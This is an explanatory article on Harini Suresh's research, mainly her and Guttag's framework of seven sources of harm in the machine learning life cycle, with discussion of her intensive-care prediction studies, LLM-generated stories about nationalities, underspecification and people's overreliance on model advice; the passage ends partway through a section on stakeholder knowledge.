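# Harini Suresh's framework of harms across the machine learning life cycle

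## Who is Harini Suresh, and how is a machine learning system made?

Harini Suresh is a computer scientist at Brown University who studies how machine learning systems come to harm people, and how the people affected could have a say in building them. Machine learning means fitting a program to past examples so it can make predictions about new cases. In her best-known work, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2021) follow a model from data collection to everyday use and name seven points where harm can enter. These range from the state of the world that the data record to the way people use the finished model.

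Her co-author, John Guttag, was her doctoral adviser at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where she earned her bachelor's degree in 2016, her master's in 2017 and her doctorate in February 2023. In a 2018 MIT News interview, *Building AI systems that make fair decisions*, she recalled planning to study only biology when she arrived and changing her mind after her first computer science class. She continued to work on medicine for some years. MIT SuperUROP's *Harini Suresh*, an undergraduate research programme page, lists a 2015–16 project on predicting deaths in intensive care under Collin Stultz. In *Peter Szolovits’ Students*, Szolovits lists her 2017 master's thesis on clinical event prediction among those he supervised.

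Guttag took her on as a doctoral student in 2017, and Arvind Satyanarayan of MIT's Visualization Group later became her second adviser. The framework paper is the second chapter of her thesis, *Context and Participation in Machine Learning* (2023). She then became a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell Tech. In September 2023, Brown University's computer science department announced her appointment, which was to start the following fall. At Brown, she now leads the Data in Society Collective, which works with journalists, activists and mental health practitioners on "community-controlled AI", a phrase from her profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

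### From loan records to a lending decision

Suresh and Guttag explain the machine learning life cycle by imagining a system that helps a lender decide on loan applications. They describe how teams typically carry out each step, which is often not how the step should be done.

The team first picks a target population, the people the dataset should describe, such as residents of the state where the lender will use the system, past loan applicants, or people with credit cards. The team can rarely reach all of them, so it collects data on a subset, called the development sample. A survey and a search of public records will produce different samples. For each person, the team records features, the inputs to the prediction (income, occupation, debt history, number of credit cards), and a label, the outcome the model should learn to predict, which here is whether the person paid back an earlier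 loan. This choice of label narrows the sample, because people who never got a loan have no repayment history.

The team next prepares the data by estimating missing values in credit histories, merging detailed medical specialities into "physician", and rescaling income to lie between 0 and 1. It then splits the records of 1,000 people, putting 600 in the training data, 100 in the validation data and 300 in the test data.

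The model itself is a function with many adjustable numbers that turns a person's features into a score. Training adjusts those numbers to optimize an objective, a formula for how wrong the model is on the 600 training records. A common choice is cross-entropy. If $y$ is 1 for a person who repaid and 0 for one who did not, and $p$ is the model's predicted probability of repayment, the loss on that person is

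$$-\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

For someone who did repay, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Training minimizes the average loss over all the records. A group with 30 of the 600 records contributes only a twentieth of the terms in that average, so a model can do rather badly on that group without raising the average much.

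Teams usually train several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best on the 100 validation records. That score is a little too high, because choosing the best score favors versions that got lucky on those records, so the team holds back the other 300 records until the end. The team may also try the model on benchmark datasets, which are existing collections used to compare models.

Evaluation needs a metric, and the choice of metric matters. In this example, a false negative is a deserving applicant whom the model would turn down, and a false positive is a recommended borrower who does not repay. Suppose that 240 of the 300 people in the test data repaid and 60 did not. A model that recommends everyone makes 60 false positives and no false negatives, so it is right 80% of the time. Another model might turn away 45 of the 60 defaulters and 45 of the 240 good borrowers. It makes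 15 false positives and 45 false negatives, so it is also right 80% of the time. Applicants would much prefer the first model and lenders would probably prefer the second, but a comparison based on accuracy alone would rate them equally.

The trained model outputs a score between 0 and 1, but the lender wants a recommendation, so somebody has to set a threshold, the score above which the system recommends a loan. Raising the threshold gives fewer false positives and more false negatives, without retraining the model. The team could also sort the scores into bands such as low risk, unsure and high risk, and have a person decide the unsure cases.

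Deployment adds more decisions. The lender needs an interface that displays the result and a recommended action, perhaps with some explanation of the model's reasoning, and applicants may need a way to contest results they think are wrong or discriminatory. The people who apply once the system is running, called the use population, may not resemble the development sample. The process is also circular, because today's decisions determine who has a repayment record the next time someone collects data.

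Suresh and Guttag sort the resulting harms into two kinds, following Solon Barocas and co-authors. An allocative harm occurs when a system withholds opportunities or resources from certain people or groups, as when a loan model keeps turning down creditworthy applicants from one neighbourhood. A representational harm occurs when a system stigmatizes or stereotypes a group. A language model that reproduces stereotypes can cause this harm even if it doesn't deny anyone an opportunity or resource. Suresh and Guttag think allocative harm gets most of the attention because people can measure it and more readily recognize it as harm.

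### Early work in intensive care

Suresh's first papers were about prediction rather than harm. They come from an earlier period of machine learning, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. But in writing them she worked through most of the life cycle with real patients' records, and some of the problems the framework names are already visible.

Suresh, Hunt and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical Intervention Prediction and Understanding using Deep Networks*, tried to predict, hours in advance, which treatments intensive-care patients would receive. They used MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records, and kept each patient's first intensive-care stay if the patient was 15 or over and the stay lasted between 12 and 240 hours, which left 34,148 stays. The data for each stay included a few fixed facts such as age and gender, 29 vital signs and laboratory results, and the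 clinicians' notes, which the team summarized as a mix of 50 topics.

They studied five interventions: invasive ventilation (a machine breathes for the patient through a tube), non-invasive ventilation (usually through a mask), vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and two kinds of fluid infusion. The model used six hours of data to predict what would happen in a four-hour window that began six hours later, a gap that gives staff time to plan. For ventilation and vasopressors, it predicted one of four outcomes: the treatment starts, stops, continues or stays off. Sliding the window along every record produced about 1.15 million examples, and invasive ventilation started in only 0.5% of them.

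The team compared two kinds of neural network with logistic regression, a standard statistical model that adds up weighted inputs. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the record hour by hour and carries a running summary forward. A convolutional network scans the record for patterns three to five hours long. The team measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random case in which the event happened higher than a random case in which it didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. For invasive ventilation, the better version of the LSTM reached 0.90, averaged over the four answers, against 0.72 for logistic regression. Predicting when ventilation would start was harder, and the scores were 0.75 and 0.60.

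About two thirds of the difference between 0.90 and 0.72 comes from one of the four answers, patients who stay on the ventilator. Logistic regression scored 0.50 there, no better than chance, although its inputs included whether the patient was already on the ventilator. This suggests that the difference reflects a weak baseline as much as a strong network. For the start of ventilation, switching to an LSTM barely helped by itself, scoring 0.61 on the ordinary measurements. The rise to 0.75 came from data preparation. The team rounded each measurement to a whole number of standard deviations from the average and gave each resulting value its own column. A missing measurement then appeared as zeros in all of its columns, whereas the ordinary version carried an old value forward or filled in an average.

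To find out which inputs the LSTM depended on, the team replaced one feature at a time with random noise and measured how far the AUC fell. Vital signs and laboratory results mattered more for invasive ventilation and vasopressors, while topics from the notes mattered more for the milder treatments. Suresh and colleagues suggest that clinicians may use more discretion with the milder treatments. Time of day helped predict when patients would come off some treatments, possibly because staff leave patients on them longer than necessary. The study's labels recorded staff decisions, which do not always match what patients need.

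Suresh told Brown CS that her change of direction began with almost exactly this problem. She was finishing a project on predicting interventions from health records when a lab meeting turned to predicting pain treatment from doctors' notes. Someone warned that people often perceive women and racial minorities to be in less pain than they are, and that the notes probably reflect this. Suresh said she knew this was true but "hadn't yet connected the dots" to her own work. Soon afterwards, she decided to focus her doctorate on the social side of machine learning.

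Her next intensive-care paper was about differences between patients. Using a single model for everyone assumes that the same inputs point to the same outcome for every patient, which is often false in a hospital. A heart rate that is unremarkable after cardiac surgery might be a bad sign in someone with an infection. A single rule for both groups has to be a compromise, and it usually favours the group that contributes more to the training average. Training a separate model for each group avoids the compromise but leaves each model with fewer examples, and sometimes very few deaths, to learn from.

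In *Learning Tasks for Multitask Learning*, Suresh, Gong and Guttag (2018) tested a compromise between one model for all patients and a separate model for each group. Using the first 24 hours of data from 32,686 MIMIC-III patients, they predicted which patients would die in hospital 36 hours or more into their stay. They counted a decision not to resuscitate, or to give comfort care only, as a death. They first trained a network to compress each patient's 24 hours into 100 numbers and reconstruct the original record from them. They then clustered the patients into three groups by those numbers, without using the outcome. Finally, they trained a multitask model in which all patients share the layer that processes the record, but each group has its own later layer, trained only on that group's patients. They mainly compared this with a single global model. Separate models for each group did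 significantly worse in every case, which is not surprising because one group contained only 107 deaths.

| Patients | Number | Death rate | AUC, global model | AUC, multitask model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 11,862 | 3.4% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| Group 1 | 6,434 | 1.7% | 0.811 | 0.829 |
| Group 2 | 14,390 | 12.4% | 0.814 | 0.821 |
| Average of the three groups | | | 0.809 | 0.823 |
| All patients pooled | 32,686 | 7.0% | 0.852 | 0.858 |

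The multitask model did slightly better in all three groups. In group 0, with the threshold set to catch 80% of deaths, about one in ten of its alarms was correct, compared with one in twelve for the global model.

The global model's pooled score of 0.852 was higher than its score in any of the three groups. This is because the pooled score also reflects how well the model ranks patients from the high-mortality group above patients from a low-mortality group, which is fairly easy. A doctor on a ward has the harder job of telling similar patients apart, and the model was weaker at this than its pooled score implied. Suresh and colleagues concluded that researchers should report results for each group as well as overall.

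The multitask model's gain disappeared when the team used 48 hours of data to predict deaths from hour 72, with an average across groups of 0.833, against 0.834 for the global model. The team suspected that the second day's records were too sparse, since staff run most routine tests on the first day. The clustering was also not clearly better than grouping patients by the unit that first admitted them. Grouping by unit gave a pooled AUC of 0.866 at 24 hours, better than the learned groups, although at 48 hours it did worse than the global model.

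Three years later, Suresh and Guttag cited this study in the framework paper as an example of how to remedy aggregation bias, their term for the problems caused by fitting one model to groups that differ. The study's results suggest that multitask learning is worth trying, but do not support much more than that. The results are for patients grouped by similar physiology or by hospital unit. Gender and ethnicity were among the model's inputs, but the study does not report how the model's performance differed by gender or ethnicity.

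## What are the seven sources of harm, and what does separating them achieve?

Suresh and Guttag begin their framework paper with an invented story about two colleagues. A medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks from past patients' records and notices that it misses more of them in women than in men. She suspects that the data contain too few examples of women who had heart attacks, so she adds more and retrains the model, and its performance for women improves. Her co-worker trains a model to predict job candidates' suitability from their résumés, using ratings that people gave to earlier candidates. The model favours men, so he adds many more women to the data, but its behaviour does not change.

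Both models performed worse for women, but for different reasons. The heart-attack model had too few examples of women. The hiring model had learned from human ratings that undervalued women, and each additional rating repeated that judgement. The data was biased in both cases, but knowing only that would not have helped either colleague decide what to do.

### The seven sources

Historical bias arises when the world that the data describe is, or was, unfair, so even perfectly sampled and measured data can produce a harmful model. The paper's example is word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program learns from large bodies of text to represent the meanings of words. In these embeddings, "nurse" is close to words for women and "engineer" is close to words for men, and embeddings trained on one decade's text reflect that decade's stereotypes. Chatbots and translation tools built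 on them can repeat the stereotypes.

Representation bias occurs when the development sample includes too few people from part of the population, so the model works badly for them. The team may have chosen the wrong target population, for example by using data from Boston for a system in Indianapolis. The sampling may be uneven, as when only people with serious symptoms get tested for an infection. Even a perfect sample can include too few members of a small group. If pregnant people make up 5% of adults aged 18 to 40, the model will have little data about them. ImageNet is a set of 1.2 million labelled images meant to cover all natural images, but about 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Shreya Shankar and colleagues found that a model trained on it was significantly worse at recognizing, for instance, a bridegroom when the picture came from Pakistan or India.

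Measurement bias arises when a team turns a construct, the idea it wants to capture, into a proxy, the thing it can record. A student's grade average is too simple a proxy for success. A count of factory workers' mistakes depends on how closely each site watches its workers, and a diagnosis is a worse proxy for illness in groups that doctors underdiagnose. Suresh and Guttag's main example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developers used arrests as a proxy for crime, but police watch minority communities more closely, so the same conduct leads to more arrests there. COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. This gap is weaker evidence of measurement bias than it seems, because the people who calculated it also had to use new arrests to identify who had reoffended.

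Aggregation bias, which comes from fitting one model to groups that differ, also arises outside hospitals. Desmond Patton and colleagues studied Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago and hired people from the community to interpret them. Some words that sounded aggressive were a local rapper's lyrics, and some emojis had meanings that a general-purpose language tool would miss.

Learning bias occurs when training choices widen gaps in performance. Differentially private training, which limits what a model reveals about the individuals in its data, also reduces the influence of underrepresented examples. Shrinking a model to save memory has a similar effect, because a model with limited capacity keeps what it learned about the most frequent features.

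Evaluation bias occurs when the benchmark does not resemble the use population. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis tools did much worse on dark-skinned women, who appeared in only 7.4% of the images in Adience and 4.4% of those in IJB-A, two common benchmarks. A tool could misclassify all of those women and still score 95.6% on IJB-A. A poor benchmark can do more damage than a poor dataset, because many teams build their models to do well on it.

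Deployment bias is a mismatch between the problem a model was built to solve and the way people use it. For example, courts have used tools designed to predict reoffending when deciding the length of sentences. Developers may also test a model as if its score alone settled the decision, when in practice a judge reads the score and may trust it too much or notice it only when it confirms a hunch.

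### The life cycle as a series of functions

Suresh and Guttag then write the life cycle as a series of functions. $X$ and $Y$ are the features and labels the team would ideally have, such as a candidate's real experience and ability. $X'$ and $Y'$ are the proxies the team actually records. The subscript $N$ marks the target population, and $n$ marks the development sample.

| Step | In symbols | Source of harm |
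|---|---|---|
| The world | the distribution of $X$ and $Y$ | Historical bias |
| Sampling | $s: X_N \to X_n,\; Y_N \to Y_n$ | Representation bias |
| Measurement | $r: X \to X',\; t: Y \to Y'$ | Measurement bias |
| Learning | $f_{\text{actual}}: X' \to Y'$ | Aggregation bias, learning bias |
| Evaluation | $k: f_{\text{actual}}, X'_m, Y'_m \to E$ | Evaluation bias |
| Decision | $h: f_{\text{actual}}, x, z \to d$ | Deployment bias |

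The team wants to learn $f_{\text{ideal}}: X \to Y$ but can only learn $f_{\text{actual}}$, which maps one set of proxies to another. The evaluation function $k$ turns the model's results on data marked $m$ into a score $E$. Those data may come from a separate process with its own sampling and measurement problems. The function $h$ produces the real decision $d$ from the model, a new case $x$ and outside information $z$, which could include a judge's own reading of the case.

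A remedy can help only if it changes the function at fault. Collecting more data changes $s$, which worked for the heart-attack model only because the diagnoses were good enough. If doctors had missed many of the women's heart attacks, the new records would have contained the same mistakes. The hiring model needed a different $t$, such as a better way of rating candidates.

A team can address historical bias by over-sampling or under-sampling so that the dataset no longer mirrors the world, but more data from the same world will not help. Aggregation bias requires a different $f$, such as the multitask model from Suresh's intensive-care work, or inputs transformed to mean the same thing in every group. Removing group membership from the inputs probably won't help, because the model is then even less able to learn how the groups differ. To reduce learning bias, a team can change the objective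 or the training method, and a more balanced sample may also help.

To fix evaluation bias, developers need to use new benchmark data or a different $k$, and report several metrics for each subgroup. In predictive policing, as in lending, people may disagree about which errors matter most. For example, the police may worry about missing dangerous people, and residents about being wrongly flagged. Deployment bias is harder to fix because $h$ depends on institutions and human habits. Suresh and Guttag suggest using interpretable models and designing interfaces that show how uncertain a prediction is.

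A hypothetical example shows why the choice of remedy matters. Two factories have 1,000 workers each, and 100 workers in each factory break a safety rule. Managers watch the second factory more closely, so they record 30 violations in the first and 60 in the second. A model trained on these records would predict twice the risk for workers in the second factory, although the true rate is 10% in both. If the company collects ten times as much data in the same way, it records 300 violations among 10,000 workers and 600 among another 10,000. The false twofold gap remains and looks more convincing, because the difference between the recorded rates is now about ten times its standard error, up from about three.

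Testing would not expose the problem either, as long as the test labels came from the same managers. The company would have to change $t$, for instance by watching both factories equally closely. If it sent more inspectors to the "risky" factory instead, the recorded gap would grow.

### From five sources to seven

Suresh and Guttag's January 2019 version of the framework listed five sources of harm: historical, representation, measurement, aggregation and evaluation bias. Its series of functions stopped at the evaluation score. A 2020 revision added deployment bias, and the 2021 paper added learning bias, which covers the privacy and model-shrinking examples.

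They also corrected the formal scheme. In 2019 they treated historical bias, like measurement bias, as a fault in $r$ and $t$, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that historical bias remains even when measurement is perfect. In 2021 they placed it in the distribution of $X$ and $Y$. The change matters in practice because in 2019 they had dismissed changes to sampling as a remedy for historical bias, while in 2021 they allowed for them.

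### How well do the categories hold up?

Suresh and Guttag say that the categories are "not mutually exclusive". The face-analysis tools, for example, probably failed on dark-skinned women because the training data contained too few of them (representation bias), and developers failed to notice because the benchmarks also contained too few (evaluation bias). Suresh and Guttag still think that describing each category separately makes the problems less confusing and easier to tackle.

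That is a fair defence of the vocabulary, but it helps less with measuring each source. *Assessing Demographic Bias Transfer from Dataset to Model* (2022), a study of software that reads facial expressions, adopted the seven sources but measured historical and representation bias together as bias in the dataset, and learning and aggregation bias together as bias in the model. It set the other three aside.

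Diagnosing the source of a harm is a bigger problem. The two colleagues saw much the same symptom and learned its cause only by trying a remedy. Suresh and Guttag give some hints. Images scraped from the web suggest representation or evaluation bias, labels that record human decisions suggest measurement bias, and a tool that advises people suggests deployment bias. But the formal scheme can't establish which bias is present in a given case, because $X$ and $Y$ are by definition unrecorded. With only $X'$ and $Y'$, a team can't tell whether two groups really differ or were only measured differently. It also needs to know how people produced the records.

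Suresh and Guttag accept this and argue that knowledge of the application and engagement with its stakeholders should guide the diagnosis. They give no table or checklist of remedies because one might imply that a complete set of solutions exists and works everywhere. This seems right to me in principle, but it leaves the hardest part of the work to the practitioner.

The scheme also assumes a known task, because someone has to know what $Y$ is and who the use population will be before they can judge whether the proxies and the sample are good enough. Developers of a general-purpose language model know neither in full. A team could also work through all seven sources without asking whether the system should exist. *Beyond Debiasing* (2021), a report from EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, argues more generally that policymakers should demand that any analysis of bias in a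 system's outcomes also assess the system's overall objectives. Suresh and Guttag leave some room for this, since they hope that knowing where a harm comes from will also help people decide when not to deploy a system.

Other researchers divide the subject differently. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023), in *A survey on bias in machine learning research*, list more than forty potential sources of bias, a more detailed list but one that is much harder to remember. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, use three categories: systemic, statistical and human. They urge people to look beyond the machine learning pipeline to the institutions around it. Suresh and Guttag's list is more useful to an engineer deciding which step to change,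 but it covers those institutions only where they affect the data or the final decision.

### Uptake and adaptation to language models

The clearest parallel in official guidance is *Bias evaluation* (Shrishak, 2025), an outside expert's report for the European Data Protection Board that does not necessarily reflect the Board's views. It makes the same point about adding data on women by contrasting heart-attack data with résumé screening, and it defines historical, representation, measurement, aggregation and evaluation bias in similar terms. Its bibliography does not list the framework paper, so it is unclear how the paper influenced the report, if it did. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also sorts sources of bias by life-cycle stage, and includes user feedback as a source.

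The original list is harder to apply to language models. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) describes "interface-induced bias", in which a feature such as autocomplete distorts a user's request before the model receives it. In Suresh and Guttag's symbols, the fault is in how $x$ is produced, and their scheme has no function for that step after deployment. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, keep all seven sources and add feedback and memory. Suresh and Guttag already partly cover feedback, since they describe the life cycle as a loop. Memory adds more, because a system that stores information from one session can carry an error into later ones without retraining.

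*LAAF* (2026), a survey of accountability for language models, also organizes harms by life-cycle stage, but it includes exploitative annotation work, environmental costs and deliberate misuse. These harms don't require a faulty prediction, so they fall largely outside the seven sources. *ECHO* (2025) tries to connect sources to consequences. It turns each life-cycle bias into a short scenario for a particular setting, then has people and a language model predict the harms. The resulting map of perceived links could help a team plan, but it does not show that the harms occur.

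### Nationality in model-written stories

Suresh has also studied representational harm in language models. In *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026) examined how models portray people from different countries. One of their concerns was a US Department of Homeland Security pilot, completed in 2024, in which immigration officers practised interviewing AI-generated refugees.

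Their first study reused 500,000 short stories from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2, models that are all now several generations old. The stories covered 50 scenarios from school, work and personal life, with two prompts for each. A neutral prompt might be for a story about an American doctor working an overtime shift. The matching "power-laden" prompt would be for a story about an American doctor caring for a patient in need, which creates a dominant character and a subordinated one. The team trained a model to identify whom each nationality described, since "Mexican" could refer to a patient or a meal.

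In the power-laden stories, 8,919 mentions of a foreign nationality described the subordinated character and 145 described the dominant one, a ratio of 61.5 to 1. Italy accounted for 42% of the dominant mentions, and nearly all of those characters were teaching someone to cook Italian food. No dominant character was described as being from an African country.

The ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompts had already made the dominant character American and left the other character's nationality open. A foreign nationality was therefore always more likely to go to the subordinated character. The differences between foreign countries are better evidence, because the prompts treated those countries alike. Characters from India, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine were new employees mentored by an American software developer in 59.3% of their appearances. Characters from a group of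 countries that included Guatemala, Haiti, Kenya and Nigeria were an American doctor's patients in 57.5% of their appearances. Characters from a third group, mostly richer countries such as France, Germany and Japan, usually appeared as friends or romantic partners.

The second study tested whether the models simply favour whichever country the prompt names. The team put each of 195 countries in the dominant role and generated 292,500 stories with GPT-4.1 Nano. Only 172 included a character with another nationality, always in the subordinated role. Prompts about Americans produced 21 of these, or 1.4% of the American stories, compared with about 0.05% of the rest. The next highest country, the Netherlands, produced six. If the models only favoured the country in the prompt, Kenyan doctors should have rescued foreigners about as often as American doctors did.

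This is reasonable evidence of a specifically American pattern, though it rests on 21 stories from one small model. Nguyen and colleagues also argue that changing the model made little difference, because 1.4% is close to the 1.8% they calculate for the first study. But the 1.8% includes neutral stories in the total, and the second study had none. Among power-laden stories alone, the first study's rate was about 3.6%, so the rate fell by more than half. The newer model, the altered wording of the prompts, or both may have reduced the problem.

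The team also compared the wording of stories about the "Global Majority", which they define as the 135 members of the UN's Group of 77, with stories about other countries. Phrases such as "mango tree" and "bustling market" were distinctive of the Global Majority stories, while "final exam" was distinctive of the others. Mentioning a mango tree is hardly harmful in itself, but one story set in Kabul called insurance "a foreign concept to many", which is closer to a stereotype. All the prompts were in English, and the models came from US companies.

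These results do not show which of the seven sources is responsible. The pattern may come from old stereotypes in the training text, from too little writing by people from the countries concerned, or from later training. *TALES* (2025), a study of model-written stories about India, gives one reason to doubt that more data would be enough. Community members marked more than 2,900 misrepresentations in 540 stories, and a lack of cultural knowledge could not explain most of them. The models seemed to have relevant knowledge that they failed to apply when writing a story. If the same is true of nationality, adding more text about Guatemala could help as little as adding more women's résumés to the hiring model.

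## Why can a system that passes its tests still do harm?

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that models with the same test score often behave differently once people use them. Test scores alone are therefore not a reasonable basis for choosing between models. Suresh is one of the paper's 40 authors.

The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do about equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. The procedure returns only one of them, and which one may depend on something arbitrary, such as the random numbers the model starts with. If the models would handle photographs from a new camera differently, the test score can't help the team pick the right one.

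A more familiar kind of failure comes from the data. Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a mole they think is cancerous, and a model trained on photographs of moles can learn to look for the ink. The ink predicts the diagnosis in those photographs, so any model with the best possible test score has to use it, and retraining would produce the same defect. When a procedure is underspecified, by contrast, training may produce a model without the defect, but nothing in the procedure favours that model.

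### Models with the same score

The simplest example in the paper is an epidemic forecast. The forecasting model divides a population of $N$ people into susceptible ($S$), infected ($I$) and recovered, and the number of infected people changes according to

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S - \frac{I}{D}$$

where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is how long the average person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so $S \approx N$ and the equation becomes $dI/dt \approx (\beta - 1/D)\,I$. Infections then grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts reveal this difference but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately.

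Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.4 per day and $D$ is 5 days. The growth rate is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. If $\beta$ is 0.3 and $D$ is 10 days, the growth rate is 0.3 − 0.1, which is also 0.2. In both cases infections double about every three and a half days at first, but the peak depends on the product $R_0 = \beta D$, which is 2 in the first case and 3 in the second. If almost everyone starts out susceptible, the share of the population infected at the peak is

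$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln R_0}{R_0}$$

or about 15% in the first case and 30% in the second. A health service that planned for the first epidemic and got the second would have half the beds it needed.

D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from these same equations, so the model was exactly right and they only had to recover $\beta$ and $D$. Even so, two fits to the same early data predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. The forecast depended on the value of $D$ at which the fitting began. Epidemiologists address this with outside information, such as how long patients stay infectious.

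A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers, so nobody can work out its equivalent versions with algebra like this. Instead, the team trained the same network many times, usually changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. They confirmed that the copies scored alike on ordinary test data, then ran stress tests on them, each built to probe one behaviour that ordinary test data do not check.

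Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. On ordinary images the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, the widest spread of the tests reported for this network. On brightened images it was only 0.3 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. Even with pixelation, though, the differences between seeds were a smaller problem than the 56-point drop in average accuracy.

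Models with similar accuracy can also disagree often. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 16% of ordinary images, on average, and on 51% of images in ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

The results for language are more worrying. The team trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, and adapted each one 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did this about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their scores and people's. In the stress test, the models scored how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The difference between the two scores shows which gender a model associates with a profession. The correlation between these associations and the percentage of women in each profession, taken from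 US employment statistics, ranged from 0.3 in some models to 0.7 in others.

This correlation measures how closely a model's associations track the job market, not how large they are, so a model at 0.7 is not necessarily more than twice as biased as one at 0.3. Accuracy was only weakly related to this measure (a rank correlation of 0.21), which suggests that a team that ran the test could pick a less stereotyped model with little loss of accuracy. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, models adapted from the same copy of BERT tended to resemble one another. A company that adapts someone else's model may therefore inherit the effects of the random seed used to train the original.

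One medical example resembles Suresh's intensive-care work, in which the time of day helped predict when treatments would end. The team retrained a model that predicts acute kidney injury, using records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They then shifted the times in the test records and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. These changes reversed different numbers of decisions in two models that differed only in their random seeds, mostly at different points in patients' records. A version trained without the time stamps did just as well on ordinary test data, so the time stamps were not necessary for that performance.

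The evidence on skin colour is weaker. Ten copies of a model for classifying skin conditions varied more on one of the darker skin types than sampling noise would easily explain (p = 0.03). But the team found no such sign in the other three skin types it checked, and it describes the result as exploratory.

All these models are at least six years old, and the size of the differences between them is weak evidence about current ones. Greater scale did not remove the problem in 2020. A larger image model, pretrained on about 300 million images, had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 points on images with altered contrast. Few organizations could afford to repeat the full experiment on a frontier language model, because they would have to pretrain it several times. Varying only the later stages of training would cost less.

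D'Amour and colleagues recommend designing stress tests for the specific application and treating each result as evidence about the particular trained model, not the training method. Teams probably need several such tests, because a language model's performance on one was usually a poor guide to its performance on another. In Suresh and Guttag's framework, the arbitrary choice happens during training, where they place learning bias, but teams miss it because of how they evaluate the model.

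### People who follow bad advice

If testing misses a fault, the person using the system might still catch it. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) tested how well people do this. They asked 175 adults to do two tasks that people find difficult, identifying which of two similar animals a picture shows (such as a leopard or a jaguar) and judging which of two photographs contains more people.

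Each participant answered 32 of these questions under four conditions. In the first, they received no advice. In the second, they saw a model's recommendation. In the third, they could also watch short videos about the model's training data, its design, its accuracy on similar questions and its output for that question. In the fourth, they had to watch the videos. All the advice came from real models, but the researchers chose the questions so that half the recommendations were wrong.

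| Share of answers that were correct | Animals | Crowds |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 58.7% | 71.9% |
| Correct advice | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| Incorrect advice | 21.9% | 35.4% |

Incorrect advice lowered accuracy by about 36 percentage points on both tasks, compared with similar questions answered without advice. In the crowd task, it therefore persuaded at least about half of the people who would have been right on their own to give the wrong answer. Participants still rejected 28.7% of incorrect recommendations, compared with 9.5% of correct ones, and were more suspicious when a photograph was dark or blurry, or when the model gave both animals nearly equal, very low probabilities.

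The videos did not help. In the crowd task, people who had to watch them agreed with the model 8 points more often than people who saw only the recommendation. In the animal task the increase was 3.7 points, which could be due to chance. In earlier studies cited in the paper, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan found that extra information, even when fake, made people agree with a model more, and Adrian Bussone and co-authors found that detailed explanations made physicians trust a diagnostic aid more even when its suggestions were wrong.

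Knowing about machine learning helped somewhat. The 19 participants who scored highest on both mathematics and machine learning resisted incorrect advice better than most of the others, but still followed it often. Among people with a middling knowledge of machine learning who had to watch the videos, those who were good at mathematics and logic did better. The study used its own test to measure these skills, which was better than relying on participants' own ratings because more people with low scores than with medium or high scores called themselves experts.

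Because half the advice in the experiment was wrong, the results look worse for the participants than they are. The real models were right on 72% to 93% of similar questions, and the videos included these figures. Someone who gets 59% of the animal questions right has good reason to follow a model that gets 80% right. If the model were right 80% of the time and people responded to its advice as they did in the study, they would get about 77% of the animal questions and 79% of the crowd questions right, well above their scores without advice. The experiment is better evidence that people can't tell which recommendations to reject than that they would do better without recommendations.

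The study had other limits. Participants worked online, nothing depended on their answers, and they earned no more for being right. They also received no feedback on the model's advice. Ming Yin and co-authors had found that seeing how a model performs can influence people more than what they have heard about its accuracy, so a doctor who uses a tool every day might learn when to doubt it. A lender may have less chance to learn this way, because it can take years to find out whether a borrower repays.

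### Who can spot these failures?

In her next projects, Suresh looked for people who know things that a model's developers don't. Researchers who design explanations of models often sort their audience into experts and novices, or by job. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue that both ways of sorting leave out too much. A doctor and a patient may both be "end users", and a "non-expert" may know a great deal about how a system affects people like them.

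They describe what someone knows by kind and by context. Formal knowledge comes from study, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from experience. Each kind can concern machine learning, the data domain (the subject the data are about), or the milieu, which is the social and physical setting. For the lending example, the grid might look like this:

| | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
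|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The mathematics of training | Using standard software to build models | Tricks learned from past projects |
| Data domain | Theories of credit risk | Using a bank's application system | Memories of similar applicants |
| Milieu | The history of redlining, in which lenders avoided certain neighbourhoods | Everyday use of automated recommendations | Having been refused a loan |

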